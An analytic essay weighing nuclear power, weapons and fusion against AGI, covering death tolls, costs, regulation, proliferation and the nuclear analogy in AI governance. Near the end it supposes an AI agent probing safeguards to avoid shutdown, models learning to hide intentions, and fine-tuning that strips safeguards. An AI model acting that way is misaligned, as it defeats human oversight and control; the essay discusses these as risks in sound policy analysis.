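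The projections assume that the risk of cancer is proportional to the radiation dose, however small. On the usual figure of a 5% chance of fatal cancer per sievert, giving 100,000 people a thousandth of a sievert each would kill five of them. People get about that much from natural sources every five months. Nobody can check this assumption directly, because a few thousand extra cancers would be too few to detect among the hundreds of millions that occur anyway.

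Coal's 25 deaths per terawatt-hour is a projection, because doctors can't tell which patients died of power-station smoke, so the fair comparison is with the projected 27,000 nuclear deaths, not the 43 confirmed ones. Even the higher figure doesn't change the ranking. Reactors have generated a little over 100,000 terawatt-hours, so 27,000 deaths would add about 0.3 per terawatt-hour, a tenth of the rate for gas. Nuclear power would have needed roughly a hundred accidents that bad to be as deadly as coal.

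The earthquake and tsunami that struck Japan in 2011 killed more than 18,000 people. The tsunami also knocked out the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station, and three reactors melted down. Japan's government has attributed one death to the radiation, that of a worker with lung cancer. Officials linked about 2,300 other deaths in Fukushima prefecture to the aftermath of the disaster. Many were old people who had been moved from hospitals and care homes, and some had fled the tsunami rather than the radiation. A smaller evacuation would probably have killed fewer people.

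### Money and waste

Nuclear power has done much worse on cost. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter", though historians disagree about whether he meant fission or fusion. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) describes two reactors in Georgia whose estimated cost rose from $14 billion to $23 billion. They ended up costing more than $30 billion. Since the 1980s, companies have abandoned 90 reactors during construction, 40 of them in the United States.

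Makarin and colleagues partly blame regulators who change the requirements during construction. China has recently built reactors in four to six years for about $2 billion each, so fission doesn't have to cost as much as it does in America. But China also has lower wages, a steady building programme and fewer ways for local people to object, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to regulation.

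Accidents are expensive too. The Chernobyl clean-up took more than 500,000 workers and about $68 billion, and the fallout made 3,110 square kilometres unfit to live in, according to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016). In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of Fukushima at 21.5 trillion yen, or about $190 billion. Spread over all the nuclear electricity ever generated, the cost of the two accidents comes to about a quarter of a cent per kilowatt-hour, which is small compared with the cost of construction. But the cost didn't always fall on the people who got the electricity. About 70% of Chernobyl's fallout landed on Belarus, which had no nuclear power station of its own and in 1991 spent 22% of its national budget on the consequences.

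Spent fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years. Finland has built a deep repository for it, but most countries still keep theirs in pools and casks, often beside the reactors. Stored fuel from power stations has killed hardly anyone so far, though seventy years is a short time compared with how long the fuel must be contained. Coal plants, by comparison, release much of their waste into the air, and that pollution already kills people.

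### What it cost to retreat

After Fukushima, Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors within months, and it closed the last in 2023. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) trained a program on hourly data from 2010 to 2017 to predict what each German power station would have generated if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output, at a cost to Germany of about $12 billion a year. Over 70% of that cost came from deaths due to air pollution. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes their estimate of about 1,100 such deaths a year.

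The published version of the study, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, 2022), lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, using data up to 2019, according to emLab's *Out of phase*. The main weakness is that the calculation assumes the reactor closures did not affect how much wind and solar power Germany had. If the closures led Germany to build renewables faster, the true cost was lower.

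Even the lower figure is much more than the accidents Germany probably avoided would have cost. Counting only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, five reactors have melted down in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. If ten German reactors had the same risk, and each meltdown cost as much as the whole Fukushima disaster, the expected loss would have been about half a billion dollars a year. Yet in a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the phase-out.

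Japan shut down all its reactors after Fukushima and burned more fossil fuel instead. Jarvis and colleagues cite a study by Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi, who found that electricity prices rose, people used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather. The three economists compared regions where prices had risen by different amounts and estimated that the increases caused about 1,280 deaths in 21 cities from 2011 to 2014. That is far more deaths than the radiation is known to have caused. But the government was also urging people to save electricity, so it is hard to tell how many turned down the heating because of the price.

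Makarin and colleagues tried to estimate how many years of life were lost worldwide because fewer reactors were built after Chernobyl. They found that the average country with nuclear power added 0.3 fewer reactors a year after the accident than before it, which adds up to 389 missing reactors across 34 countries over 38 years. They used satellite data to estimate how much a new nuclear power station reduces air pollution in the nearest city, and converted the result into about 816,000 years of life saved per station. Multiplying that by the 389 missing reactors gives 318 million years of life lost.

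They warn that this figure "should not be interpreted literally", and it looks far too high. One reason seems to be a mix-up of units, because 389 is the number of reactors, while 816,000 is the figure for a whole power station, which often has two or more reactors. If 389 reactors were added steadily over 38 years, they would have generated about 53,000 terawatt-hours. Had coal generated all of that instead, it would have killed about 1.3 million people. If each lost ten years of life, the total would be 13 million years, less than a twentieth of the published figure.

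Chernobyl is also unlikely to have been responsible for all 389. *Scientific American* argues that the accident was only one of several things that held nuclear power back, and American utilities had stopped ordering reactors in 1978, eight years earlier. Still, if Chernobyl accounted for even a tenth of the 1.3 million deaths, the retreat it caused killed several times as many people as the highest projection above for the accident itself.

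Some of the retreat may have been due to fossil-fuel companies' political donations rather than caution. Makarin and colleagues found that American fossil-fuel companies increased their campaign donations by about 40% relative to other firms in the 1986 election cycle, and that these donations became associated with votes against nuclear power. The retreat also worsened safety. Democracies built few new reactors, so they kept old ones running longer, and old reactors have more accidents.

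### How safe is safe enough?

Regulators had to decide how much risk to allow before they had much experience of accidents. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes early attempts to estimate the risk. In the 1960s, one group of analysts estimated that a reactor would have a major accident no more than once in 500 years. Another group's estimates were so low that, even at the pessimistic end, a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had one accident. Government staff considered both groups' results useless.

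In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, for a better estimate of the risk of reactor accidents. His team's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) used fault trees, diagrams that trace a disaster back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose a reactor needs at least one of two pumps, and each fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000. But if a fire disables both one time in 1,000, the fire is the main danger, and adding a third pump in the same room would hardly help.

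Overlooking a shared cause like that fire can make a system look far safer than it is. The manufacturer General Electric put the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down in an emergency at less than one in 400 trillion. Other experts put it between one in 100 and one in 10,000. In West Germany, a single manufacturing defect had already disabled a reactor's shutdown relays.

Critics found flawed calculations and missing data in Rasmussen's study, and early in 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over reactor safety, partly rejected it. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, notes that the study had rated that type of accident as one of the most likely. But the study had paid too little attention to human error. Poorly trained operators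 with confusing instruments had switched off the reactor's most important safety system.

In 1986 the NRC set a goal that reactor accidents should raise neighbours' risk of accidental death by no more than 0.1%, and that running the reactor should raise their risk of dying of cancer by no more than the same proportion. Since nobody can measure such small risks directly, engineers work with the chance of core damage, meaning the fuel overheats badly enough to break down or melt. The NRC's benchmark is one in 10,000 per reactor per year. Makarin and colleagues put the yearly chance at about one in 20,000 for older American reactors and less than one in a million for new designs.

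If each of the world's roughly 440 reactors had a one in 10,000 chance of core damage per year, core damage would occur somewhere about every 23 years. The actual rate has been worse, at one in 4,000, which is about five times the figure for older American reactors. That rate is based on only five meltdowns, three of which were caused by the tsunami at Fukushima, and the Chernobyl design would never have got an American licence. But shared causes like the tsunami are easy to leave out of a fault tree. Wellock notes that it would take generations of operation to confirm the estimates of less than one in a million.

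### Are the rules too strict?

Regulators limit everyday radiation exposure as well as the risk of accidents. Because they assume that every dose carries some risk, they require operators to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", allowing for cost. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider both the assumption and the requirement, and to decide on any application for a new reactor within 18 months. He did this partly to supply electricity for AI.

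Critics of the rules say that there is little good evidence of harm below about a tenth of a sievert, and that cells can repair some radiation damage. If they are right, operators spend money preventing harm that doesn't exist, which makes reactors more expensive and leads people to burn more coal. Guerra and Khlaaf reply that international scientific bodies have repeatedly reviewed the alternatives and kept the assumption, because there isn't enough human evidence to replace it. They add that the requirement already lets an operator stop when a further reduction would cost too much for its benefit. They attribute the industry's safety record to its rules and practices, since neither radiation nor fission is inherently safe.

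Both sides have a point, partly because they are talking about different rules. Three Mile Island had a strong containment building and released little radiation. Chernobyl, which had a dangerous design, careless operators and no such building, contaminated much of Europe. This is good evidence for rules about containment, shutdown and training, but not that cutting a worker's dose from very small to even smaller saves anyone. France's experience also suggests that a country can keep serious safety rules and still build quickly.

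### Two lessons for AGI

People who want AGI soon can argue from this history that excessive caution causes deaths. The victims of a meltdown are reported on the news, but nobody knows who died because Germany burned more coal. If AGI would cure diseases, the people who die before it arrives are just as easy to overlook.

Those who want strict control of AI can draw the opposite lesson from the same history. Guerra and Khlaaf argue that reactors look safe today because regulators assumed they were dangerous. If so, relaxing the rules because the death rate is low could lead to more deaths.

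We can try to weigh these claims for nuclear power because people survived its accidents, counted the dead and changed the rules. After Three Mile Island, the industry took human error seriously. After Chernobyl, countries improved their safety standards and installed faster shutdown systems (GZERO Media, 2026). Much of the strict regulation that Guerra and Khlaaf defend came after a disaster, as did much of the knowledge critics use to argue that some rules are excessive.

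We might never get that information about an AI that could cause extinction. Suppose the AI saves 100,000 lives a year but also has a one in 10,000 chance each year of killing all eight billion people. That is 800,000 expected deaths a year, eight times as many as it saves. Yet there is a 99.5% chance that the first 50 years would pass without a disaster, with five million lives saved. If the yearly risk were one in ten million instead, the expected deaths would be only 800 a year and banning the AI would be a terrible mistake, but its first 50 years would almost certainly look the same.

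## How do nuclear weapons and fusion change that balance?

Nuclear power looks good partly because the calculation leaves out nuclear weapons. Including them makes fission look more like the imaginary AI that saves 100,000 lives a year, because it brings a steady benefit and most of the harm it could do would come from a single disaster that hasn't happened.

### The toll so far

The two bombs the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki had killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of 1945. Defenders say the bombings saved more lives than that by ending the war without an invasion. Historians still argue about whether Japan would have surrendered anyway.

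Nuclear tests have probably killed more people than the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki did, though nobody can identify most of the victims. Governments exploded more than 500 bombs in the open air, mostly before 1963, and the fallout spread around the world. In 1991 International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, a campaign group, projected 430,000 cancer deaths from these tests by 2000 and 2.4 million eventually. Like the larger estimates for Chernobyl, these figures are based on the assumption that even tiny doses of radiation do some harm.

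On those numbers, the attacks and tests had killed roughly 600,000 people by the end of the century. Kharecha and Hansen's central estimate was that reactors had prevented 1.84 million deaths by 2009, but the true figure could be under half a million. Fission has therefore probably saved more lives than it has taken, but the margin is very uncertain.

This counts only what happened and leaves out several near-disasters. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which went through most of the steps needed to explode. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system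 reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm. Sunlight on clouds had set off the system.

It's hard to know how close any of these incidents came to disaster. If Petrov had believed the satellite warning, his superiors might still have doubted that the United States would start a war with five missiles, but they would have had only minutes to think about it.

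### How likely is a nuclear war?

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986. It had 12,187 in January 2026, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the annual count by a peace research institute in Stockholm. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of them are on missiles kept at high alert. The total has been falling because Russia and the United States have dismantled old warheads faster than countries have deployed new ones, but SIPRI expects it to start rising soon.

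A large nuclear war could kill several hundred million people directly. Famine might kill many more, because smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests. In 2022 a team led by the climate scientist Lili Xia estimated that more than five billion people could starve within two years of a war between the United States and Russia. This is close to a worst case, because it assumes that 150 million tonnes of soot reach the upper atmosphere and that countries stop trading food. Other modellers think much less soot would get that high.

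*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 specialists and 41 superforecasters on how likely nuclear weapons are to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median estimate was 5% among specialists and 1% among superforecasters, or about 0.25% and 0.05% a year if the risk is spread evenly over the period. The table multiplies these probabilities by three possible death tolls.

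| Yearly chance of catastrophe | If it kills 10 million | If it kills 100 million | If it kills 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (superforecasters) | 5,000 expected deaths a year | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| 0.25% (specialists) | 25,000 | 250,000 | 2.5 million |

Reactors save about 68,000 lives a year if the alternative is coal. Suppose a nuclear catastrophe would kill 100 million people. Fission then saves more lives than it is expected to take if the superforecasters' probability of a catastrophe is right, but fewer if the specialists' is. Lives saved equal expected deaths when the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.068%, or about one in 1,500, and nobody can measure a probability that precisely. If gas would have replaced the reactors, they save only 8,000 lives a year, which is fewer than the expected deaths from weapons under either forecast.

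The forecasts aren't very consistent. In Karger's earlier tournament, in 2022, superforecasters gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. That is also about 0.05% a year, although a war that kills 800 million people should be much rarer than one that kills 10 million or more. The forecasters and dates were different, but the most likely explanation is that nobody can tell such small probabilities apart. If the 2022 figure is right, the expected death toll is at least 400,000 a year, and the superforecasters' verdict changes too.

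This calculation suggests that reducing the chance of nuclear war matters more than most decisions about reactors. It covers fission as a whole, so it doesn't support closing reactors, which would not remove any warheads. The specialists thought six practical measures, including a secure communications network for leaders in a crisis, would together halve the risk. Using their probability and assuming a war would kill 100 million people, that would save an average of 125,000 lives a year, nearly twice as many as all the world's reactors save. But the specialists gave the communications network only a 15% chance of adoption.

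### Did the bomb keep the peace?

The calculation so far leaves out the benefits of nuclear weapons, which many people think are large. The Second World War killed at least 70 million people. No war on that scale has happened since, although the United States and the Soviet Union were enemies for more than 40 years. The usual explanation is deterrence, meaning that neither side dared to attack because the other could destroy it in return. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, respondents who thought the risk was low often gave deterrence as a reason.

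If nuclear weapons prevent one world war a century, they save an average of 700,000 lives a year. That would be more than every figure in the table except the largest, and ten times the number reactors save. So the verdict on fission depends much more on how many wars the bomb prevents, and how likely it is to cause one, than on electricity.

Nobody can rerun the years since 1945 without the bomb to see whether a third world war breaks out. The memory of two terrible wars, the American troops kept in Europe and much greater trade between countries may also have helped keep the peace. Long gaps between great wars had also happened before the bomb existed. In 2018 the computer scientist Aaron Clauset calculated that the peace would have to last at least another century before statistics alone could distinguish it from a lucky run.

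The record says equally little about the danger. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year, there would still be a 44% chance of getting through the 81 years since 1945 without one. If it were 0.1%, the chance would be 92%. A yearly risk much above 3% looks unlikely, but the record can't separate 1% from 0.01%, and in the table a difference of that size would change everything. (There is also a bias, since a big enough war would have left fewer people to do the sum.)

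Nuclear weapons don't always stop the countries that have them from fighting each other. India and Pakistan fought in 1999 and again in May 2025, when India struck air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, according to SIPRI. Both countries then took care not to escalate. Deterrence may have kept that conflict short, which is a smaller benefit than preventing it.

It seems common sense that fear of nuclear weapons made leaders in Washington and Moscow more careful. But the fear works only if there is a real chance that somebody will use them, so the protection can't be fully separated from the danger.

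### Reactors without bombs

About 30 countries generate nuclear electricity, and only seven of them have nuclear weapons. Israel and North Korea have the weapons but no nuclear power stations. So a country can have either without the other, but one with the right kind of civil programme can later decide to build weapons.

A bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Enrichment gets easier as it goes on, because most of the work is in removing large quantities of uranium-238 early on. Reaching the roughly 4% that a power station needs takes more than half the work of reaching the 90% used in bombs, and reaching 60% takes nearly all of it. The plutonium that forms in ordinary reactors stays in the intensely radioactive spent fuel until someone extracts it chemically, a process called reprocessing.

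A country that buys its fuel and never reprocesses it can therefore run reactors for decades without getting much closer to a bomb. The United States has supply agreements on roughly these terms with nearly 50 countries, according to *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024). Peaceful and military uses overlap more than the paper suggests. It draws a sharp line between them because it holds that bomb-grade enrichment and reprocessing have no peaceful purpose, but France reprocesses fuel for its power stations, and the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactors or bombs.

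American officials understood this problem early. A report for the State Department in March 1946, much of it Oppenheimer's work, concluded that inspectors could never police enrichment plants that belonged to rival governments. It proposed that an international authority should own the uranium mines and the dangerous plants, and let countries run only the safer reactors. Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a version of this proposal to the United Nations in June. He added that no country should be able to veto punishment for violations, and that the United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. It was also building its own, and the Baruch Plan was never adopted.

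President Eisenhower tried nearly the opposite approach in 1953. Under Atoms for Peace, the United States shared reactors, fuel and training with countries that promised to use them peacefully. The programme led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, and helped many countries start nuclear research. It also helped some of them towards weapons. India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974, used plutonium made in a research reactor from Canada, with heavy water from the United States.

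The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, combined sharing with inspection. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to get them and to let the IAEA check their nuclear material. In return, they would receive help with peaceful uses, and the five countries that already had the bomb would work towards disarmament. The treaty has 191 parties (Kuramitsu, Shetty and Kimball, 2025, *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting*).

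In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Nine have it now. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and then joined. *No Consensus, Again* (Bandarra, 2026) credits the treaty with a central role in limiting the spread. That is probably right, though American promises to defend countries such as Germany and Japan also gave them less reason to want a bomb. The treaty has been much less successful at achieving the disarmament it promised.

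### The treaty in 2026

About every five years, the members review the treaty at a conference. The one that ended on May 22, 2026, was the third in a row to close without an agreed statement. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The five recognised nuclear powers, which agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific commitments to rely less on their own weapons. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had expired in February.

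Iran is the hardest test of the inspections. Before June 2025 the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Israel and the United States then bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and they have been at war with Iran again since February 2026. Inspectors visited the power station at Bushehr in September but have seen none of the other facilities (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). In November the agency reported that it couldn't rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. The United States, Britain, France and Germany pressed Iran on November 19 to let the inspectors back in (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

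The inspections hadn't stopped Iran from enriching uranium almost to bomb grade, but through them the world knew how much it had. The bombing may have set the programme back, but it also left the world not knowing where the uranium is. Both outcomes are reasons to keep enrichment plants out of national control, as the Americans proposed in 1946, but no government with such a plant is likely to give it up now.

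### Why a fusion plant can't run away

The energy from fusion is easier to separate from the danger than the energy from fission. The largest bomb ever exploded, a Soviet one in 1961, yielded 50 megatons, nearly all from fusion. A fusion power station would join the same light nuclei, but it could not explode like a bomb or melt down like a fission reactor.

A fusion plant has no chain reaction to hold back. The nuclei join only while the fuel stays extremely hot, so engineers have to work to keep the reaction going. Most designs hold the fuel, a thin electrically charged gas called plasma, in a magnetic field. If a magnet fails or air leaks in, the plasma touches the wall, cools and stops reacting, though this may damage an expensive machine. Portfolio's *Évtizedek óta ígérik* (2026) notes that the plasma can collapse within thousandths of a second.

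A fusion machine would also contain very little fuel, a few grams at most, and would need more every few seconds. A fission reactor holds many tonnes, enough for a year or more. Even after the reactor shuts down, its fuel gives off enough heat to melt if the cooling fails, which is how three cores melted at Fukushima.

*Global Fusion Energy Trends* (2026), a report by the European Union's fusion agency, Fusion for Energy, calls fusion "inherently safe". The agency exists to promote fusion, and the phrase is a bit generous. One of the two fuels is tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that leaks easily and gets into water. Neutrons from the reaction also make the machine's steel radioactive, typically for decades or a century rather than many thousands of years. These are hazards for workers and perhaps for neighbours, but they don't threaten a continent. Britain and the United States have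 both decided to regulate fusion separately from fission reactors.

### What a bomb-maker could do with one

The neutrons are also the main weapons risk. If somebody put ordinary uranium around the plasma, the neutrons would turn some of it into plutonium. A commercial plant could make about 10 kilograms a week this way, according to slides from Princeton University (2025). The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb.

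Glaser and Goldston, in *Proliferation Risks of Magnetic Fusion Energy*, still think the risk can be much lower than with fission, provided that designers allow for inspection from the start. They consider three ways to cheat:

- A country could build a small fusion machine in secret. Even on optimistic assumptions it would make 3.5 kilograms of plutonium a year, less than half a bomb's worth. It would also draw about 40 megawatts from the grid and leak traces of tritium that inspectors could detect tens of kilometres away.
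- It could slip uranium into a plant that inspectors know about. But a fusion plant has no use for uranium, so finding any at all would give the game away. In a fission reactor, inspectors have to work out whether some of the uranium is missing.
- It could throw the inspectors out and make plutonium openly. This is the most worrying case, because a large plant could produce a lot very fast. The country would first have to get the uranium into the plant, though, and other governments would have some time to react.

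Inspectors might be able to catch the second kind of cheat from outside the plant. Plutonium production causes some fission, which gives off antineutrinos, particles that pass through any wall. *Detectability of Covert Fissile Material Production in Nuclear Fusion Reactors* (2025) calculates that a detector could easily spot a plant making 8 kilograms of plutonium in a month. Production spread over a year would still be detectable in one common design, but harder to detect in another that uses molten salt.

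The law is further behind than the technology. IAEA inspections cover uranium, plutonium and similar material. A fusion plant that isn't secretly producing any of these has none on site, so inspectors may have no clear right to visit it. The treaty doesn't cover tritium either. Tritium can't make a bomb alone, but a few grams can make a fission bomb much more powerful. Goldston wants new rules for both fusion plants and tritium. Goldston and Glaser (2011) discuss laser fusion separately from the magnetic machines. Laser fusion squeezes tiny pellets of fuel somewhat as a hydrogen bomb does, and they warn that research on it has already spread secret knowledge about weapon design.

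Having a fusion plant is still far from having a hydrogen bomb, which needs a fission bomb to set it off. A country with fusion power but no uranium or plutonium would not have that fission bomb.

### Still waiting

In 1955, three years after the first hydrogen device exploded, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. More than seventy years later, no fusion plant supplies electricity.

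Shankland (2026) acknowledges in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* that only one machine has got more energy out of fusion fuel than it put in. The National Ignition Facility in California did this in December 2022, when its lasers delivered about 2 megajoules and the fuel released about 3. But the lasers drew around 300 megajoules from the grid, far too much for the machine to work as a power station.

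JET, in England, released a record 69 megajoules of energy, about as much as burning two litres of petrol. WEST, in France, held a plasma for 1,337 seconds but produced no useful fusion power. Fusion for Energy points out that no machine yet combines high output with the endurance and reliability that a power station needs.

Thirty-five countries are building ITER, the largest fusion project, in the south of France. In the autumn of 2026 its engineers were still testing magnets before installing them, according to *«Искусственное солнце» всё ближе к запуску* (2026). ITER should eventually produce ten times as much fusion power as it takes to heat the plasma, but it will never generate electricity.

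Private companies promise to be faster. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, Shankland's employer, said in August that its test machine would start within months, and it plans a power station in Virginia for 2030 to 2032. Helion has a contract to supply Microsoft from 2028. ABC Color's *La fusión nuclear acelera impulsada por la inversión privada* (2026) reports that investors put $4.48 billion into fusion in the year to July 2026, 69% more than in the year before, partly because AI data centres need so much electricity. It forecasts large-scale use only between 2040 and 2050. The companies' dates deserve some suspicion, since many have not been independently checked.

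Caution explains very little of this delay. The bomb came first because it was easier to build. It has to hold its fuel together for less than a millionth of a second and can destroy itself in the process, whereas a power station has to do this all day for decades. Fusion power is also an example of a powerful technology that isn't very dangerous, because the reaction tends to stop when something goes wrong. The delay has still done harm, since cheap fusion in the 1970s could have replaced a great deal of coal. If fusion power arrives in the 2040s, it will save many lives only where coal is still being burned, as is true of new fission reactors.

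## How far does the nuclear comparison apply to AGI?

Nuclear history can support opposing opinions about AGI, depending on which part of it one chooses. The retreat from nuclear power suggests that too much caution kills people, and the arms race suggests that countries can build something terrible and then be unable to get rid of it. Anyone who uses the comparison has to explain which part of the history AGI resembles and why.

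*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that seek lessons for AI from the nuclear case. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases and the web for English-language work that combined AI with terms such as "arms control" and "Atoms for Peace", then followed up the citations in that work. The review included only works that were mainly about AI, examined a nuclear case or theory in some depth and made recommendations. These criteria probably favour the analogy, because someone who studied it and found no lessons may have made no recommendations and so been excluded.

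Some of the works study how scientists and governments handled the bomb in its first years, when nobody knew what it would lead to. Others ask how rival powers can avoid a war over AI, what treaties or international bodies could do, or how a country should regulate its own AI companies. Toby Ord looks at how Soviet spies got secrets out of Los Alamos. He infers that developers shouldn't leave safety research until just before they finish AGI, because the main ideas would leak and rivals would be close behind. A group of researchers combined an arms race with a patent race in one model and found that spending on safety can raise the risk by encouraging developers to launch immature systems sooner.

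Hatz mainly finds that the comparison can help even where the cases differ. It supplies theories of deterrence and arms control, and it helps people avoid plans that failed. It also makes bold proposals easier to discuss, since governments seriously considered international control of atomic energy in 1946. One of the reviewed works, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, adapts mutual assured destruction to AI. Each power would hold back from building superintelligence because the others could sabotage its data centres. Spelling out the parallel also reveals a weakness. A country that wrecks its rival's data centres first might avoid retaliation, whereas one that launches nuclear missiles first can still expect destruction, because its enemy has more missiles hidden in submarines.

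Hatz is probably right, but the claim is modest because almost any large historical episode can suggest useful questions. Whether we can learn anything about the costs and benefits of AGI from nuclear history depends on how alike the technologies are.

### Four technologies side by side

The AGI column assumes that companies build it from something like today's models.

| | Fission power | Fusion power | Nuclear weapons | AGI |
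|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains | Electricity users, and people who would otherwise breathe coal smoke | Nobody yet | Countries that have them and their allies; everyone, if they prevent wars | Its owners first, potentially everyone |
| Worst accident | A meltdown that contaminates a region | A wrecked machine and a tritium leak | A nuclear war that starts by mistake | Possibly human extinction |
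| Does it act on its own? | No | No | No | Yes, if it runs as an agent |
| Ease of copying | Years of construction | Years of construction | Hard, even with the design | As easy as copying a file, given the chips to run it |
| Scarce inputs | Usually enriched uranium | Tritium | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips |
| Who controls it | Companies and states | Companies and states | States | Mostly companies |
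| Knowledge of the science | Very good | Good for the reaction, weaker for the plasma | Very good | Poor |
| Chance to learn from accidents | Good | Good | Good, except after a full-scale war | Good with weak systems, perhaps none with the strongest |
| Can safe and harmful uses be separated? | Mostly, by inspecting enrichment and reprocessing | Mostly, by checking for uranium | No, the threat of harm is the use | Hardly |

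AGI resembles nuclear weapons in how bad its worst accident could be, and nuclear power stations in how widely it could benefit people. It differs from all three nuclear technologies in how easily it can be copied and how well scientists understand it.

### Differences that change the answer

The breadth of AGI's benefits is a reason to build it. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, whereas AI is useful in nearly every industry. A country that gives up reactors can get electricity from other sources, but there might be no other way to get as much extra research, teaching and medical advice as AGI could provide. However, only the benefits that narrow AI and existing tools couldn't supply count in favour of building AGI.

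AGI's autonomy is an argument against building it. A fire might reach the room that holds both of a reactor's pumps, but only by chance. An AI agent trying to avoid a shutdown could test each safeguard and attack the weakest. Fault trees treat failures as accidents, so they would badly understate the danger from such an agent.

Easy copying also mostly counts against building AGI. Klyman and Piliero note that other countries can fairly easily spot reactors, fuel and centrifuges crossing a border, whereas very little can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it openly. Users can also cheaply remove its safeguards by training it a little more. Suppose each holder of a dangerous technology has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 0.9% a year with nine holders, the number of countries that have nuclear weapons, and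 63% with 1,000. Copying spreads the benefits as well, and a company that runs a model on its own computers can repair it for every user at once, but one bad copy could do more harm than many good ones could undo.

The lack of a good theory of AI is another reason for caution. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor layer by layer, measuring the neutrons as they went. From these measurements they predicted that it would sustain a chain reaction once they laid the 57th layer, and it did. AI developers can't calculate in advance at what size a model will learn to hide its intentions. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* argues that the American government understood the science of the bomb but doesn't have the same grasp of AI. Even with a good theory, physicists badly underestimated the yield of the Bravo test, so AI developers, who lack one, should probably expect more mistakes.

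Restraint is easier for AI than for ordinary software because anyone training a leading AI model depends on a handful of chip suppliers. AI Frontiers replies that smugglers have already taken many advanced Nvidia chips to China, that Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and that better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed. Chips also emit no radiation for inspectors to detect, as Girish Sastry and colleagues acknowledge in one of the works Hatz reviews.

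The improvement in algorithms is the most serious of these problems. A simple bomb still needs several kilograms of plutonium, much as it did in 1945. If the computing needed for a dangerous AI fell by two-thirds each year, a rule that now applies to anyone with 100,000 chips would have to apply to anyone with about 1,200 in four years' time. On the other hand, chips go out of date within a few years, while plutonium lasts for thousands, so if a government cut off the supply of chips, the existing stock would become much less useful.

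It also matters how much a country loses by coming second. AI Frontiers argues that even an old and crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while AI becomes more useful by degrees. If so, a country could fall slightly behind without disaster, which would make restraint easier. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, however, considers the possibility that a large enough lead becomes permanent. The leader would then have little reason to accept limits. The United States and the Soviet Union could agree on limits because each knew that the other could destroy it.

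### What the critics say

Klyman and Piliero think the differences between AI and nuclear weapons matter more than the similarities, chiefly because AI has no equivalent of the line between civil and military nuclear programmes. The same system that helps a chemist make a new drug could help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

This means restraint sacrifices more. A treaty can ban bomb-grade uranium without shutting down nuclear power plants, but a limit on general AI blocks cures along with weapons. Narrow AI is probably the closest equivalent to a civil nuclear programme, since a system that reads mammograms can't design a nerve agent, whoever owns it. Aguirre's plan to allow AI tools and forbid AGI can be seen as an attempt to draw the line that Klyman and Piliero say is missing. That line would be much less precise than an enrichment level, and engineers could cross it by connecting tools.

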